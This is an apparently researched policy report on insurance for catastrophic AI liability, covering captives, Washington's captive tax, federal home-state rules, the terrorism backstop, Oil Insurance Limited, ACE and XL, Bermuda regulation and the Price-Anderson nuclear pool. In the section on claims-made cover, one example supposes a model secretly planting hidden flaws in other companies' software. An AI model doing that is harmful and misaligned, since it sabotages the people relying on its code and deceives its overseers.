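Alaska Airlines' captive, ASA Assurance, made the fullest legal case against Kreidler. Chubb, a commercial insurer, covered the airline group's injured workers in many states under policies with high deductibles, and ASA reimbursed the group's companies for those deductibles. Kreidler appeared to treat all of ASA's risk as located in Washington, on the theory that ASA insured financial losses to companies based there, no matter where the workers were hurt. ASA, which was licensed in Hawaii, replied that self-insurance was not insurance, that the *Todd Shipyards* line of cases protected contracts made outside Washington, and that a state could tax only the share of risk within its borders. The law firm DRM, which advises captives,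 called Kreidler's theory novel in JD Supra's *Captive Insurance Quick Links*, but acknowledged that if he was right, most or all of the risk could be in Washington.

In March 2020, before ASA's scheduled hearing, Kreidler suspended his cases at the legislature's request. The next year the legislature passed a bill he had asked for, 49 to 0 in the Senate and 96 to 1 in the House (Washington State Legislature, *Final Bill Report 2SSB 5315*, 2021).

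The Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 48.201 RCW Captive Insurance* requires a captive that insures a Washington-based company to register, pay $2,500 and remit 2 percent of its premiums for "Washington risks". This is the share of its business that depends on risks in the state, or on losses and injuries that arise there, and the captive may estimate it from sales, property or payroll. The timing or nature of a captive's payment cannot create a Washington risk, which rules out the theory Kreidler used against Alaska Airlines. The law gave him a secure legal basis for the tax and for back taxes to 2011, but without interest or penalties. A study for his office estimated that the tax would raise $2.5 million a year and that captives owed more than $29 million for past years, according to Insurance Journal's *Washington Commissioner’s Captive Insurer Bill Signed into Law* (2021).

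The law does little for people whom a captive's owner might injure. A captive must show audited assets that exceed its liabilities by at least $1 million and an ability to pay debts as they fall due. Neither test depends on the size of its policies. A captive with $1 million of surplus and a $2 billion policy could pass both, because it owes no claim until an accident happens. The legislature also declared that it did not want Washington to become a domicile, so the state relies on Arizona, Hawaii or Vermont to judge whether the captive is sound.

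### The home-state rule and California's tax

Congress had already simplified the taxation of such cover in 2010. The statute, now part of the U.S. Code's *State-Based Insurance Reform* (2019), leaves surplus lines placements to the insured's home state and applies the same rule to direct purchases from a nonadmitted (unlicensed) insurer.

A pure captive's policy seems to fall under the statute, though this is disputable. The statute covers insurance that a buyer is "permitted" to place with an unlicensed insurer, and before 2021 Washington had not permitted direct purchases. It also bars other states from taxing but does not expressly authorize the home state to tax a contract made entirely elsewhere. *Todd Shipyards* rests partly on decisions about due process, a constitutional limit that Congress cannot waive. Still, a company challenging its home state's tax would have a weaker case than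 Todd had against Texas, because both its headquarters and some of its risks would be in the taxing state.

When several affiliates share one policy, the home state is that of the affiliate with the largest share of the premium. If a San Francisco developer and its Texas data-centre subsidiary share a captive policy, with $4 million of premium attributed to the parent and $6 million to the subsidiary, the home state is Texas. Because the group owns the insurer that sets the premiums, it has some influence over which state qualifies.

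Several AI developers are based in California. The *California Insurance Code* lets a company based there buy its own insurance from any nonadmitted insurer, provided it pays the tax. The rate is 3 percent, and the California Franchise Tax Board's *Nonadmitted Insurance Tax Return* (2025) applies it to the whole premium, including the part for risks outside the state. A developer that paid its captive $10 million would owe California $300,000. A Seattle company with a fifth of its risks in Washington would owe that state $40,000 on the same premium.

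California does not license captives. NAIC's *Captive Insurance Company Laws* (2024), a survey of state statutes, lists "No provision" for the state. A San Francisco developer must therefore license its captive outside the state, and where it does so affects who supervises the captive but not the California tax. Arizona charges captives no premium tax and requires a pure captive to hold only $250,000 of capital.

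The home-state rule also prevents other states where the developer's model might injure people, such as Ohio, from setting conditions on the captive's policy beforehand. California could set some, but the 2010 statute stops states from creating their own eligibility standards, such as a much higher capital requirement, for unlicensed insurers based in the United States.

### A $2 billion loss and a $200 million captive

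Suppose a developer owns a captive with $200 million of capital, and the captive has issued the developer a liability policy with a $2 billion limit. One of the developer's models then causes $2 billion of damage to other people.

Without reinsurance, the captive pays $200 million and the developer owes the other $1.8 billion. The group loses the full $2 billion, as it would have without a captive, because the developer's shareholders supplied the captive's capital and no outsider has agreed to bear any of the loss. A captive can smooth losses from year to year and between subsidiaries. One that insures 10,000 delivery vans will have fairly predictable claims, but the vans' owner would have had the same claims without it.

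Under a related distinction in federal tax law, companies can generally deduct insurance premiums but not money they set aside for their own losses. To tell the two apart, courts ask whether an arrangement actually shifts and distributes risk. In 2019 the Tax Court held that Syzygy, a small Delaware captive owned by a tank manufacturer, did not shift or distribute risk convincingly enough to count as insurance, partly because its premiums had no actuarial basis.

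A captive can still help the injured if its parent fails. Suppose the developer had kept the $200 million in its own bank account and gone bankrupt, owing $2 billion to the injured and $2 billion to lenders of equal rank. The injured would receive $100 million of it. If the captive held the money and its policy required payment to the injured, they could receive all $200 million. But if the captive had lent $150 million back to its parent, as Arizona's regulator may allow, it would have only $50 million left, or 2.5 cents for each dollar owed to the injured.

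Reinsurance moves risk out of the group. If reinsurers agree to cover the $1.8 billion above the captive's first $200 million, and all of them pay, the injured are paid in full and the group loses $200 million plus the price of the reinsurance. But $1.8 billion of reinsurance would be hard to find, because AI insurance of that size is not for sale. With $300 million of reinsurance, the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover, the captive could pay $500 million.

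Fronting protects claimants if a captive or its reinsurers default. The table assumes that the developer is bankrupt and has no other money for the injured.

| Arrangement | Paid to the injured | Loss that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Captive without reinsurance | $200 million | The injured bear $1.8 billion |
| Captive with $300 million of reinsurance | $500 million | The injured bear $1.5 billion |
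| Captive with $1.8 billion of reinsurance | $2 billion | None |
| The same, but reinsurers that owe $450 million fail | $1.55 billion | The injured bear $450 million |
| The same failure, with a fronting insurer | $2 billion | The fronting insurer bears $450 million, less any collateral |

The fronting insurer owes the whole $2 billion because it issued the policy. If it issued the policy in New York, an injured person could also sue it over an unpaid judgment under state law, because the insurer could not claim the federal exemption that defeated Renata Wadsworth's suit. Alaska Airlines' arrangement protected workers similarly, because their claims were against Chubb and did not depend on ASA's solvency.

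In return, the fronting insurer would ask for collateral in case the reinsurers failed. If the captive had no reinsurance, the collateral would have to be close to $1.8 billion.

### Captives for data centres

Captives are growing quickly, and AI is one reason. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth in Captive Insurance* (Naik, 2026) cites figures from the trade publication Captive Review showing that more than 6,000 captives now write about $240 billion of premiums worldwide, nearly a fifth more than two years ago. Michael Serricchio, who leads the captive business of the broker Marsh in the United States and Canada, expects "explosive growth" in their use for data centres. He would not discuss individual companies, and Naik does not give the number of captives that insure data centres. Marsh earns money from advising on captives, so his forecast should be discounted somewhat.

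It is still plausible. A large data centre can cost more than insurers usually cover at one site, and many stand on cheap land exposed to tornadoes, floods or drought. A captive can take part of the risk, and its owner can invest the premiums until they are needed for claims.

Most of this growth has little bearing on catastrophic liability. Serricchio mentioned liability, but also construction, property and surety, which guarantees that a contractor will finish the work. An engineer can estimate what it would cost to rebuild a data centre, and a tornado that hits one in Texas does not damage another in Ohio. If a captive that insures property runs out of money, the loss usually falls on the company that chose to rely on it, or on its lender. Liability for a model's actions is not limited by a replacement cost, and the loss would fall on outsiders if the captive could not pay.

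### Captives in the terrorism insurance programme

Government money can make a thinly capitalised captive look much stronger. The clearest example is the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after reinsurers withdrew from terrorism risk following the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Act created a government backstop, which covers losses above the amount that private insurers pay. Any insurer licensed by a state is eligible, including a captive.

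Under the terms Congress set in 2019, the government pays nothing unless an attack that the Treasury has certified costs insurers more than $200 million in total. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20 percent of its premiums from the previous year in the lines of insurance that the programme covers. Above that, the government pays 80 percent. For a loss *L* and premiums *P*, the federal share is

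0.8 × (*L* − 0.2 × *P*),

up to a limit of $100 billion a year for the whole programme.

Suppose terrorists destroy property that one insurer has covered for $2 billion. If the insurer is a large commercial company with $5 billion of premiums, its deductible is $1 billion, and the government pays $800 million. A captive with $10 million of premiums has a deductible of only $2 million, so the government pays nearly $1.6 billion and the captive owes the remaining $402 million. With $200 million of capital, the captive would need about $202 million of reinsurance, compared with $1.8 billion without the programme.

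The deductible works for ordinary insurers because premiums are a fair measure of their size. Premiums are a poor measure of a captive, which may insure one enormous risk for an owner worth many times its capital. An owner can also reduce the deductible by setting a lower premium, though the saving is modest in this example. The government charges insurers nothing in advance, but the Treasury can later recover some of its payments through surcharges on commercial policyholders across the country, so other businesses could help pay for the captive's loss.

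One good reason to admit captives is that commercial insurers often exclude nuclear, chemical and biological attacks, and a captive can insure its owner against them with federal support. The Treasury certified no attack in the programme's first two decades, so the government has not had to pay for one. But an AI backstop with the same formula would attract developers in the position described above, who cannot buy $1.8 billion of reinsurance but can form a captive in a few months. A legislature could avoid the problem by basing the deductible on the policy limit or on the owner's assets. A deductible of 20 percent of a $2 billion limit would be $400 million, whatever premium the captive charged.

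### Whether a mandate should accept pure captives

If a law required frontier AI developers to carry liability insurance, the cheapest way to comply might be to set up a captive with little capital. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes a mandate for catastrophic risks that would bar pure captives and encourage a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company but states that it did not fund the research.

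Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Insurers can counteract this by inspecting the company, charging more for dangerous conduct or refusing to cover it. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than the company's reduced care causes. He thinks this is possible for frontier AI because developers have other reasons to take too little care, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and the prospect that bankruptcy will limit what they pay.

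A pure captive does not supply the outside check that this argument requires, because its owner appoints the directors, supplies the information and sets the price. An underwriter who thought a new model too dangerous to insure would be telling their own employer not to release it. If a mandate accepted such a captive, developers could comply while relying on their own judgement of the risk.

A fully funded captive arguably does not need to supervise its owner, because the owner still bears the whole loss. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 billion catastrophe from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving $40 million a year on average. A developer with $2 billion locked in its captive would save the full $40 million and has good reason to buy the precaution. A developer with $200 million in its captive and nothing else to lose would save only $4 million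 and has reason to refuse. A developer with a commercial policy and a $50 million deductible would save $1 million, unless the insurer noticed the precaution and cut the premium. On these numbers, a fully funded captive gives a better incentive than a commercial insurer that doesn't monitor precautions.

Barring captives could also turn the mandate into a ban on training models, since nobody sells cover on this scale. Developers could form a mutual, but only if enough of them agreed on its terms.

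The reply addresses the problem of judgment-proof developers well, but it does little about overconfident ones. Founders who believe the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million would see almost no benefit in the $30 million precaution, however much of their money was at risk. An outside insurer that thought a catastrophe more likely could insist on the precaution. Full funding would also be expensive, since at a 10 percent cost of capital, $2 billion would cost the developer $200 million a year before any income on the fund. The richest developers could afford this more easily than their smaller rivals.

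Trout's exclusion is too broad if the purpose of the mandate is to guarantee compensation, because $2 billion in trust is worth the same to injured people whoever owns the insurer. The exclusion makes more sense if the purpose is to have someone other than the developer judge the risk. A law could serve both purposes by accepting a pure captive only if it held the full limit in trust and an independent insurer or reinsurer kept a substantial share of the loss. That company would have its own money at stake when it examined the model.

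## Oil Insurance Limited, ACE and XL, three offshore insurers founded by their customers

A pure captive leaves a loss with its owner unless reinsurers share it. Companies that wanted to share catastrophic losses have founded insurers together, most often in Bermuda. Oil Insurance Limited (OIL), which oil companies set up in the early 1970s, still belongs to its policyholders. ACE and XL, which large companies from many industries set up in 1985 and 1986, became ordinary publicly traded insurers within eight years.

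### What OIL covers

Sixteen oil companies formed OIL in December 1971, according to HMRC's *OT14840*, a page in the British tax authority's oil taxation manual. Insurers had cut back their cover for property damage, wells out of control and pollution. A 1969 blowout off Santa Barbara, California, had drawn attention to the pollution risk. OIL's chief executive recalled at the company's fortieth anniversary that the insurance industry had doubted it would survive (Oil Insurance Limited, 2012). OIL renamed itself Everen Limited in 2022 (Carrier Management, 2022), but most documents about it use the older name.

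OIL mainly insures its members' own property. *A Guide to Oil Insurance Limited (OIL)* (2013), by Marsh, a broker that places energy insurance, lists coverage for physical damage, terrorism, and the cost of controlling and redrilling wells. The policy also covers liability for sudden and accidental pollution if the member discovered it within 40 days and reported it within 120. It excludes all other third-party liability, as well as lost profits.

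If a member's refinery exploded, OIL would pay to rebuild it and would compensate neighbours poisoned by escaping chemicals, but not neighbours injured by the blast. The oil companies founded a separate insurer for general liability in 1986, Oil Casualty Insurance, now called Everen Specialty. An AI pool that copied OIL's policy would insure its members' data centres and perhaps one kind of harm to outsiders.

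In 2013 an applicant to Oil Insurance Limited needed at least $1 billion of assets, an investment-grade credit rating or acceptable security, and an acceptable ten-year loss record. At least half its assets or revenue had to come from energy, which included mining, chemicals and electricity. In 2022 the members added hydrogen, biofuels and carbon capture, according to Bernews' *Oil Insurance Declares $350 Million Dividend* (2022).

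OIL raised its limit from $300 million to $400 million per loss in January 2015, as Insurance Journal (2014) reported. When the rating agency Standard & Poor's upgraded OIL from A- to A in September 2018, it had more than fifty members with over $3 trillion of assets, and its limits totaled more than $19 billion, according to Oil Insurance Limited. Five more members had joined by April 2021.

Like every insurer, OIL holds much less money than it has promised to pay. In March 2013 its assets exceeded its liabilities by about $3.9 billion, enough to pay thirteen members the full $300 million each at once. Its results vary widely from year to year. It lost $675.6 million in 2018, then made $1.03 billion in 2019 and $467 million in 2020, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Profits slide at OIL as mutual welcomes five new members* (2021). Investments produced $420 million of the 2020 profit.

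### How members pay for past losses

OIL pays a loss out of its own funds and then collects the money from its members over the next five years, whereas a commercial insurer estimates next year's losses and charges for them in advance. The steps below follow Marsh's account of the 2013 formula, parts of which OIL has since changed.

OIL starts with each member's assets, taken from its audited balance sheet. It weights them by type, so that a dollar of offshore platform counts for more than a dollar of pipeline, and reduces the weight if the member accepts a larger deductible. A member's share *s* for the year is its weighted assets divided by the total for all members. This share is locked in, and the member owes that fraction of the year's losses even if it later shrinks. If *L* is the pool's total loss in a year, the premium in year *t*, before expenses, is

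*P*ₜ = ⅕ × (*s*ₜ₋₁*L*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ₋₂*L*ₜ₋₂ + *s*ₜ₋₃*L*ₜ₋₃ + *s*ₜ₋₄*L*ₜ₋₄ + *s*ₜ₋₅*L*ₜ₋₅).

For example, a member has 10 percent of the weighted assets in year 1, when another member's refinery burns down and the pool pays $300 million. The first member owes $30 million, or $6 million a year for five years. It then sells half its assets, so its share for year 2 is 5 percent. The pool pays $400 million that year, and the member owes $20 million, or $4 million a year for five years. No further losses occur.

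| Year | For the year 1 loss | For the year 2 losses | Premium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $6 million | None | $6 million |
| 3 to 6 | $6 million a year | $4 million a year | $10 million a year |
| 7 | None | $4 million | $4 million |
| Total | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |

The member whose refinery burned down also pays its share of the loss. If its share is 10 percent, it will return $30 million of the $300 million it received, and the other members will bear the remaining $270 million.

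The example assumes that the members share the whole loss, but in 2013 they had to share only 60 percent of it. For the remaining 40 percent, a member could join a second pool, go without cover, or collect the full claim and repay that part over five years as a retrospective premium. Under the last option, a member with a $310 million loss and a $10 million deductible would collect $300 million and repay $120 million, at $24 million a year. If it had a 10 percent share of the pool, it would also owe $18 million of the shared part, for a total of $138 million.

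The choice affects how much a member gains from being careful. Suppose a safety measure would cut the yearly chance of a $300 million loss by 2 percentage points, saving $6 million a year on average. A member with a 10 percent share of the pool gains $600,000 of that if it shares all its losses, and about $2.8 million if it repays 40 percent of its own losses and shares the rest. In either case, the member also avoids deductibles and lost profits, which OIL does not cover.

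OIL required a strong safety record for admission but otherwise did little to check members' safety. Its premium formula treated all companies in the same sector alike, and Marsh listed the absence of engineering inspections among the advantages of joining. In March 2014 the shareholders voted to adjust each member's premium for its own losses (Oil Insurance Limited, 2014). Marsh described the adjustment as a comparison of the member's five-year record with the average. This works only when losses are frequent enough to tell a careless company from an unlucky one, and AI catastrophes would be too rare for that.

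### Hurricanes and the cap on one event

OIL caps the total it pays its members for any one event. Since 2015 the cap has been $1.2 billion for most events. If five members with $400 million policies each lost $400 million in an earthquake, their claims would total $2 billion, so each would receive 60 percent, or $240 million.

OIL lost $2.8 billion in 2005, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Oil Insurance Ltd. Aggregation Limits Increased* (2007). Hurricane Katrina alone cost it $1 billion, the cap at the time. Instead of waiting five years to recover the money, OIL added about $800 million to that year's premiums after Katrina and another $900 million after Hurricane Rita, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Affirms OIL's 'A-' Rating, Off CreditWatch; Outlook Stable* (2005). The extra $1.7 billion came to about 60 percent of the year's losses.

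The five-year schedule therefore suits ordinary years. After a catastrophe, a pool that needs to replace its capital may have to demand money just when its members have the most repairs to pay for. In 2002, S&P was already worried that OIL's capital could fall further before it collected what members owed. S&P expected cash flow to take 18 to 30 months to catch up with losses, according to Insurance Journal's *OIL Ratings Affirmed* (2002).

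After the 2005 losses, OIL cut its cap to $500 million, then raised it to $750 million in 2007. By 2013 it had also limited the Atlantic hurricane losses shared by all members to the first $300 million each year. Members with property in the storms' path paid the rest through separate pools, so a mining company in Australia no longer had to help cover most of the damage to platforms in the Gulf of Mexico.

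OIL could separate hurricane risk because a map shows which members are exposed to it. AI developers would find it harder to separate a shared risk, since nobody knows in advance whose models have the same flaw. They could cap the payout for one event. When OIL's cap leaves a shortfall, an oil company with an investment-grade rating bears it, but if an AI developer were bankrupt, the people injured would bear it.

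### What a member owes on leaving

A pool that collects after a loss needs a way to stop members from leaving with their debts unpaid. Leaving OIL frees a member from new losses, but it must immediately pay everything it would have paid over the next five years for losses that have already happened. The member in the table could leave at the end of year 3, having paid $16 million, but it would then owe the other $34 million.

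Nine members, with about 12 percent of OIL's weighted assets, left on January 1, 2007, according to Insurance Post's *OIL to lose 9 members at 1/1*. Miller reported in *OIL strikes it rich* that their exit payments helped OIL to a second year of income after its 2005 losses. The exit charge did not stop these members from leaving, but because of it the remaining members did not have to pay the leavers' share.

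Because a member owes this money whether or not it leaves, auditors typically require it to record the debt in its accounts. Bermuda's supervisor and S&P both gave OIL some credit for these debts when assessing its capital. That is reasonable if the members can pay, so OIL watches their credit ratings and can demand a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) from any member whose rating falls too low. It also requires collateral in advance from a member with more than 30 percent of a pool.

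These safeguards would be costly for a pool of AI developers. In a pool of three equal members, each would have a third of the pool and would have to post collateral before any loss. A young company without a credit rating might have to post collateral whatever the pool's size. A catastrophe that led governments to restrict AI could damage every member's credit at once, when the pool needed them to pay.

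An exit charge also works better for property than for liability. An engineer can estimate the cost of a burnt refinery within months, but lawsuits can take ten years. Suppose a liability pool estimates a loss at $500 million, and a member with a 10 percent share leaves and pays $50 million. If the claims finally cost $1 billion, the remaining members must cover the other $50 million of its share. A contract could let the pool bill former members later, but then a member that left could never be sure it owed nothing more.

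### ACE and XL

The shortage of liability cover that led Congress to pass the 1986 Act on risk retention groups also hurt companies far too large for most of those groups. Manufacturers of chemicals, drugs and cars might need hundreds of millions of dollars of cover against one mass lawsuit. Most would bear or insure the first part of a loss and buy excess cover for the rest, but insurers had almost stopped selling excess cover.

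The insurance broking group Marsh & McLennan and the bank J.P. Morgan organised ACE and XL. Thirty-four large companies founded ACE in 1985, and 68 founded XL in 1986. Together the founders put up hundreds of millions of dollars and became the shareholders and first customers. ACE's cover began once a loss passed $100 million, and XL's began at $25 million, which filled much of the gap below ACE's.

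If a company with the full range of coverage from XL and ACE faced a $200 million judgment, it would pay the first $25 million itself or through ordinary insurers, XL would pay the next $75 million, and ACE would pay the last $100 million. The high starting points excluded routine claims, such as slips and falls in a customer's warehouses, so ACE had few claims to handle and could operate with a small staff.

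ACE and XL both sold a version of claims-made cover, which normally covers only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. Older liability policies were usually occurrence policies, which cover injuries that happen during the policy year no matter when the victims sue. These had proved expensive for insurers when workers sued over asbestos under policies that were decades old. ACE and XL modified claims-made cover by letting a customer report an injury during the policy year, so that later claims from the same cause would fall under that year's policy.

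The change let the insurers close their books on a year much sooner. They could also raise the price or exclude a known problem at the next renewal, so customers bore more of the risk of slow-developing harm. For example, a developer might discover that its model had planted hidden flaws in other companies' software after its insurer had stopped renewing its policy. An old claims-made policy would normally pay nothing, even if it was in force when the model wrote the code.

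The founders of ACE and XL incorporated both companies in the Cayman Islands, and Bermuda became their base. Neither place taxed corporate profits. An insurer in Bermuda could start quickly and did not need an American state to approve its prices or policy wording, which mattered because the policies were unusual and the customers were in a hurry. Bermuda also had managers, lawyers and actuaries who already served hundreds of captives. American buyers had to pay a federal excise tax of 4 percent on the premiums, but they could not get the cover at home.

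### How long customer ownership lasted

XL's parent sold shares to the public in 1991, and ACE did so in 1993. The companies that had created the two insurers lost control of them within a decade of their founding. ACE bought the property and casualty business of the American insurer Cigna in 1999, and in 2016 it bought the insurer Chubb and took its name. The French insurer AXA bought XL in 2018 for about $15 billion.

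Commercial cover had become easier to find by the late 1980s, so the founders needed their own insurers less. They could sell their shares to outside investors, and ACE and XL could use investors' money to sell to new customers. American tax law also discouraged customer ownership. From 1986, American policyholders that jointly owned an offshore insurer could owe tax on their share of its profits from insuring them, even if it paid them no dividends.

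OIL's members have less reason to sell. A company joins by buying one share for $10,000, and its votes grow with the premiums it pays and its years of membership. Since members repay the pool's losses themselves, an outside investor would add little, and what each member owes under the formula ties it to the pool. Customers have owned OIL for more than fifty years, which suggests these terms work, though three insurers are too few to show which feature mattered most.

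Customer ownership may also suit property insurance better than liability insurance. Everen Specialty, OIL's sister company, struggled to insure energy companies against liability. It made underwriting losses in each of the five years before November 2025, when the rating agency AM Best downgraded it from A- to B++. The Royal Gazette reported that old claims had kept costing more than expected and that the company's capital had shrunk. Bermuda Re's *Voltage drops at Everen Specialty after AM Best downgrade* noted that the downgrade did not affect OIL, which S&P rates.

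In May 2026 Everen Specialty agreed to transfer its excess liability business for energy companies to Mereo, a commercial insurer in Bermuda. Everen Specialty continued to service existing claims, and Mereo took over new and renewed policies from June 1 (Mereo Insurance, 2026). The customers still have cover, as ACE's and XL's customers did, but a commercial insurer now decides whether to renew it.

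This history suggests that an AI pool owned by its customers could start a market that commercial investors later enter. That would be a success for anyone who mainly wants cover to be available. But it would be a setback for a law that relied on developers to inspect one another, because they would lose control of the insurer and its safety conditions when they sold it.

### Bermuda's rules

ACE and XL began under Bermuda's Insurance Act of 1978. The minimum capital for a general insurer was $120,000, with a larger margin for insurers with more premiums or unpaid claims. Regulators relied heavily on the founders' judgement, which was reasonable when the founders were large companies insuring themselves.

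Bermuda later sorted general insurers into classes by whom they insured. The current rules are lightest for a pure captive and slightly stricter for a group captive that does at least 80 percent of its business with its owners. Large insurers that sell to the public are in Class 4, the strictest class, which requires at least $100 million of capital. ACE and XL could not have expanded into that market under a captive's licence.

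A group captive must still hold at least $250,000, or more if its premiums or reserves are large. For a pool with $50 million of premiums and no claims, the formula gives about $5.6 million. If the pool had promised five developers $1 billion each, that would be about one-tenth of a cent per dollar promised. The Bermuda Monetary Authority, the supervisor since 2002, can demand more and must approve the business plan. As in Vermont, that discretion would matter far more than the formula.

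The Authority treats commercial insurers more strictly. Under the Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Insurance (Prudential Standards) (Class 4 and Class 3B Solvency Requirement) Rules 2008* (2008), a formula adds capital charges for risks such as falling bond prices and operational failures. These insurers also file their own assessments of how much capital they need, and the Authority's *2024 Year-end General Business Handbook* (2024) includes separate returns on natural and man-made catastrophes. Directors certify each year that the company has met its capital requirements, as Oil Casualty Insurance's directors did in a *Declaration of Compliance* (2018).

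A Bermuda insurer can pay $1,000 to apply for a change to a prudential standard or an exemption from it, according to a schedule published by Bermuda Laws. An exception can be sensible, as when the Authority gave OIL credit for part of what its members owed, but an AI pool with much weaker members might ask for the same credit.

In 2016 the European Union accepted Bermuda's rules for commercial insurers as equivalent to its own, but not those for captives. A law that accepted cover from any Bermuda insurer could admit a company with $250,000 of capital as well as a well-capitalised one.

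### An injured American's position

If a developer's model injured people in Ohio, and both the developer and its Bermuda insurance pool became insolvent, no guaranty fund would pay the victims. Ohio could not inspect the pool or use the powers that the 1986 Act gives it over risk retention groups. A Bermuda court would handle the pool's insolvency, much as a Cayman Islands court handled National Warranty's.

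Injured people could have trouble collecting even from a solvent pool. The policies that ACE and XL developed generally send disputes to private arbitration in London under modified New York law. OIL's policies also use New York law and English arbitration. Injured people cannot normally start that arbitration, and they may never learn what the arbitrators decided. If they sued the pool under New York's rule on unpaid judgments, the pool could argue that the rule does not apply because it issued the policy in Bermuda.

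An offshore insurer can offer policyholders more protection than this. It must keep a trust fund in the United States to join the NAIC's list of foreign surplus lines insurers, but an insurer that sells directly from Bermuda does not have to join. OIL can also reinsure a member's captive when the captive reinsures a policy issued by an admitted fronting insurer, which would restore guaranty fund protection.

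An American legislature could require offshore insurers to be fully funded and open to direct lawsuits, as in the earlier permit example, and to hold the funds in an American trust and accept the jurisdiction of American courts. For a $1 billion policy, full funding would eliminate most of the savings from insuring in Bermuda, because the pool could no longer promise more than it held.

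## Nuclear power's liability pool and mutual insurer in the United States

An American nuclear operator cannot leave its industry's liability pool while its reactor is running, because federal law makes taking part a condition of the licence. By contrast, a company can leave Oil Insurance Limited once it has paid its share of past losses. The nuclear pool is based on the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 after electricity companies had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, enforces the Act.

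Two institutions insure different losses from nuclear power in the United States, though proposals to copy the nuclear model for AI often treat them as one. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an association of commercial insurers, sells cover for harm to the public and divides its income among those insurers, not among the power plants. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual that the electricity companies own, and it insures their own plants. When harm to the public exceeds the limit of ANI's policy, the operators, rather than either insurer, pay the excess through retrospective premiums that the Price-Anderson Act imposes on every large reactor.

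| | ANI's policy | Retrospective premiums | NEIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the loss | Commercial insurers and their reinsurers | All operators of large reactors | The electricity companies that own NEIL |
| What it pays for | Harm to the public | Harm to the public above ANI's limit | The operators' own damage, cleanup and outages |
| Amount | $500 million per site | About $158 million per reactor | At least $1.06 billion per site |
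| Source of the duty | Price-Anderson Act | Price-Anderson Act | NRC regulation |

### What a risk retention group could copy

NEIL pays for damage to the insured site, decontamination, some of the costs of closing a plant early, and long interruptions of the electricity supply, according to FLAIA's *Nuclear Electric Insurance*. If AI developers set up a similar insurer, it would pay nothing to people injured by a model. The developers also could not set it up as a risk retention group, because those may insure only liability.

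NEIL's main policy is titled *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy*, but the liability it covers is largely the operator's duty to clean up its own site. A regulator could reasonably say that this kind of liability falls outside the 1986 Act.

The operators' retrospective premiums are a better match because they cover third-party liability and require companies in the same business to pay for one another's accidents. A risk retention group could require the same of its members by contract, but it could not make every competitor join.

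### $500 million from ANI, then $158 million from every reactor

The main section of the Price-Anderson Act in the U.S. Code, *Indemnification and limitation of liability*, generally requires large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell. American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that sells it. Its limit has been $500 million per site since January 2024, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised the requirement from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. The limit applies over the site's lifetime, so a large claim would leave less cover for later accidents. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this policy, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

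ANI's limit in 1957 was $60 million, or more than $600 million in today's money. After nearly seventy years of experience, commercial insurers still risk no more on one site, adjusted for inflation, than they did at the start.

The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Order Adopting Report of Examination* listed 22 member insurers of ANI in 2020, each with a fixed percentage of the risk. The members passed 34 percent to NEIL, foreign nuclear pools and other reinsurers. On the $450 million policy of the time, that left the members with $297 million, of which Everest Reinsurance, which had the largest share by a small margin, would have borne about $38 million.

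Insurers can commit this much to ANI because they exclude nuclear accidents from nearly all their other policies. Without the exclusion, an insurer might owe money on ANI's policy, on a supplier's liability policy and on thousands of damaged homes after the same accident. However, in 2020 ANI also reinsured $116 million of NEIL's property cover, so a single accident could have cost ANI's members about $413 million.

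Once damage to the public exceeds $500 million, every reactor in the pool owes an equal share of the excess. If *D* is the damage in millions of dollars, the charge per reactor is

min((*D* − 500) / 95, 158).

The pool consists of 94 operating reactors and the closed first unit at San Onofre in California. At $158 million each, these 95 reactors would contribute about $15.01 billion. If a court finds that the damage may exceed this, the NRC can add a surcharge of up to 5 percent, or $7.9 million per reactor, which raises another $750 million. With ANI's $500 million, the total is $16.26 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the same figure, rounded to $16.3 billion.

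Operators would pay a full charge over several years. In 2005 Congress set the maximum charge at $95.8 million per reactor, with no more than $15 million due in any one year, both in 2003 dollars, according to the Energy Department's *Price-Anderson Indemnification*. The NRC adjusts the amounts for inflation every five years. If the yearly limit has kept its proportion to the total, it is now about $24.7 million per reactor, and a full charge would take seven years to collect. The whole pool would raise about $2.35 billion a year.

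| Damage to the public | ANI's policy pays | Each reactor owes | Left unpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million, over two years | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million, over about seven years | $3.7 billion |

A company with ten reactors would owe $1.66 billion after the largest accident in the table, even if it happened at a competitor's plant. Oil Insurance Limited weights each member's share by its assets, but the nuclear pool charges the same for a large reactor near a city as for one in a desert. The company whose reactor caused the accident pays no more per reactor than anyone else.

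Injured people might need the money much faster than the operators have to supply it. If a year's instalments do not cover the valid claims, the NRC must ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. Later premiums repay the advance with interest. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available funds, roughly $2.4 billion, a federal district court must approve a plan that ranks the claims. The plan can reserve money for people whose cancers appear years later.

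The size of the pool depends on how many reactors stay in it. In 2018 it had 102, including three closed ones (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The NRC can let a closed reactor leave the pool once its spent fuel has cooled enough. Each departure now lowers total coverage by about $166 million, so a drop to 60 reactors would bring it to about $10.5 billion.

### The liability cap

The $16.3 billion is also the most that the industry can owe the public for one accident. If damages exceed that amount, the Act commits Congress to consider what further relief is needed, but it guarantees no amount. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that the cap does not limit the harm itself. Compensation for Japan's 2011 Fukushima accident has already reached several times the American cap.

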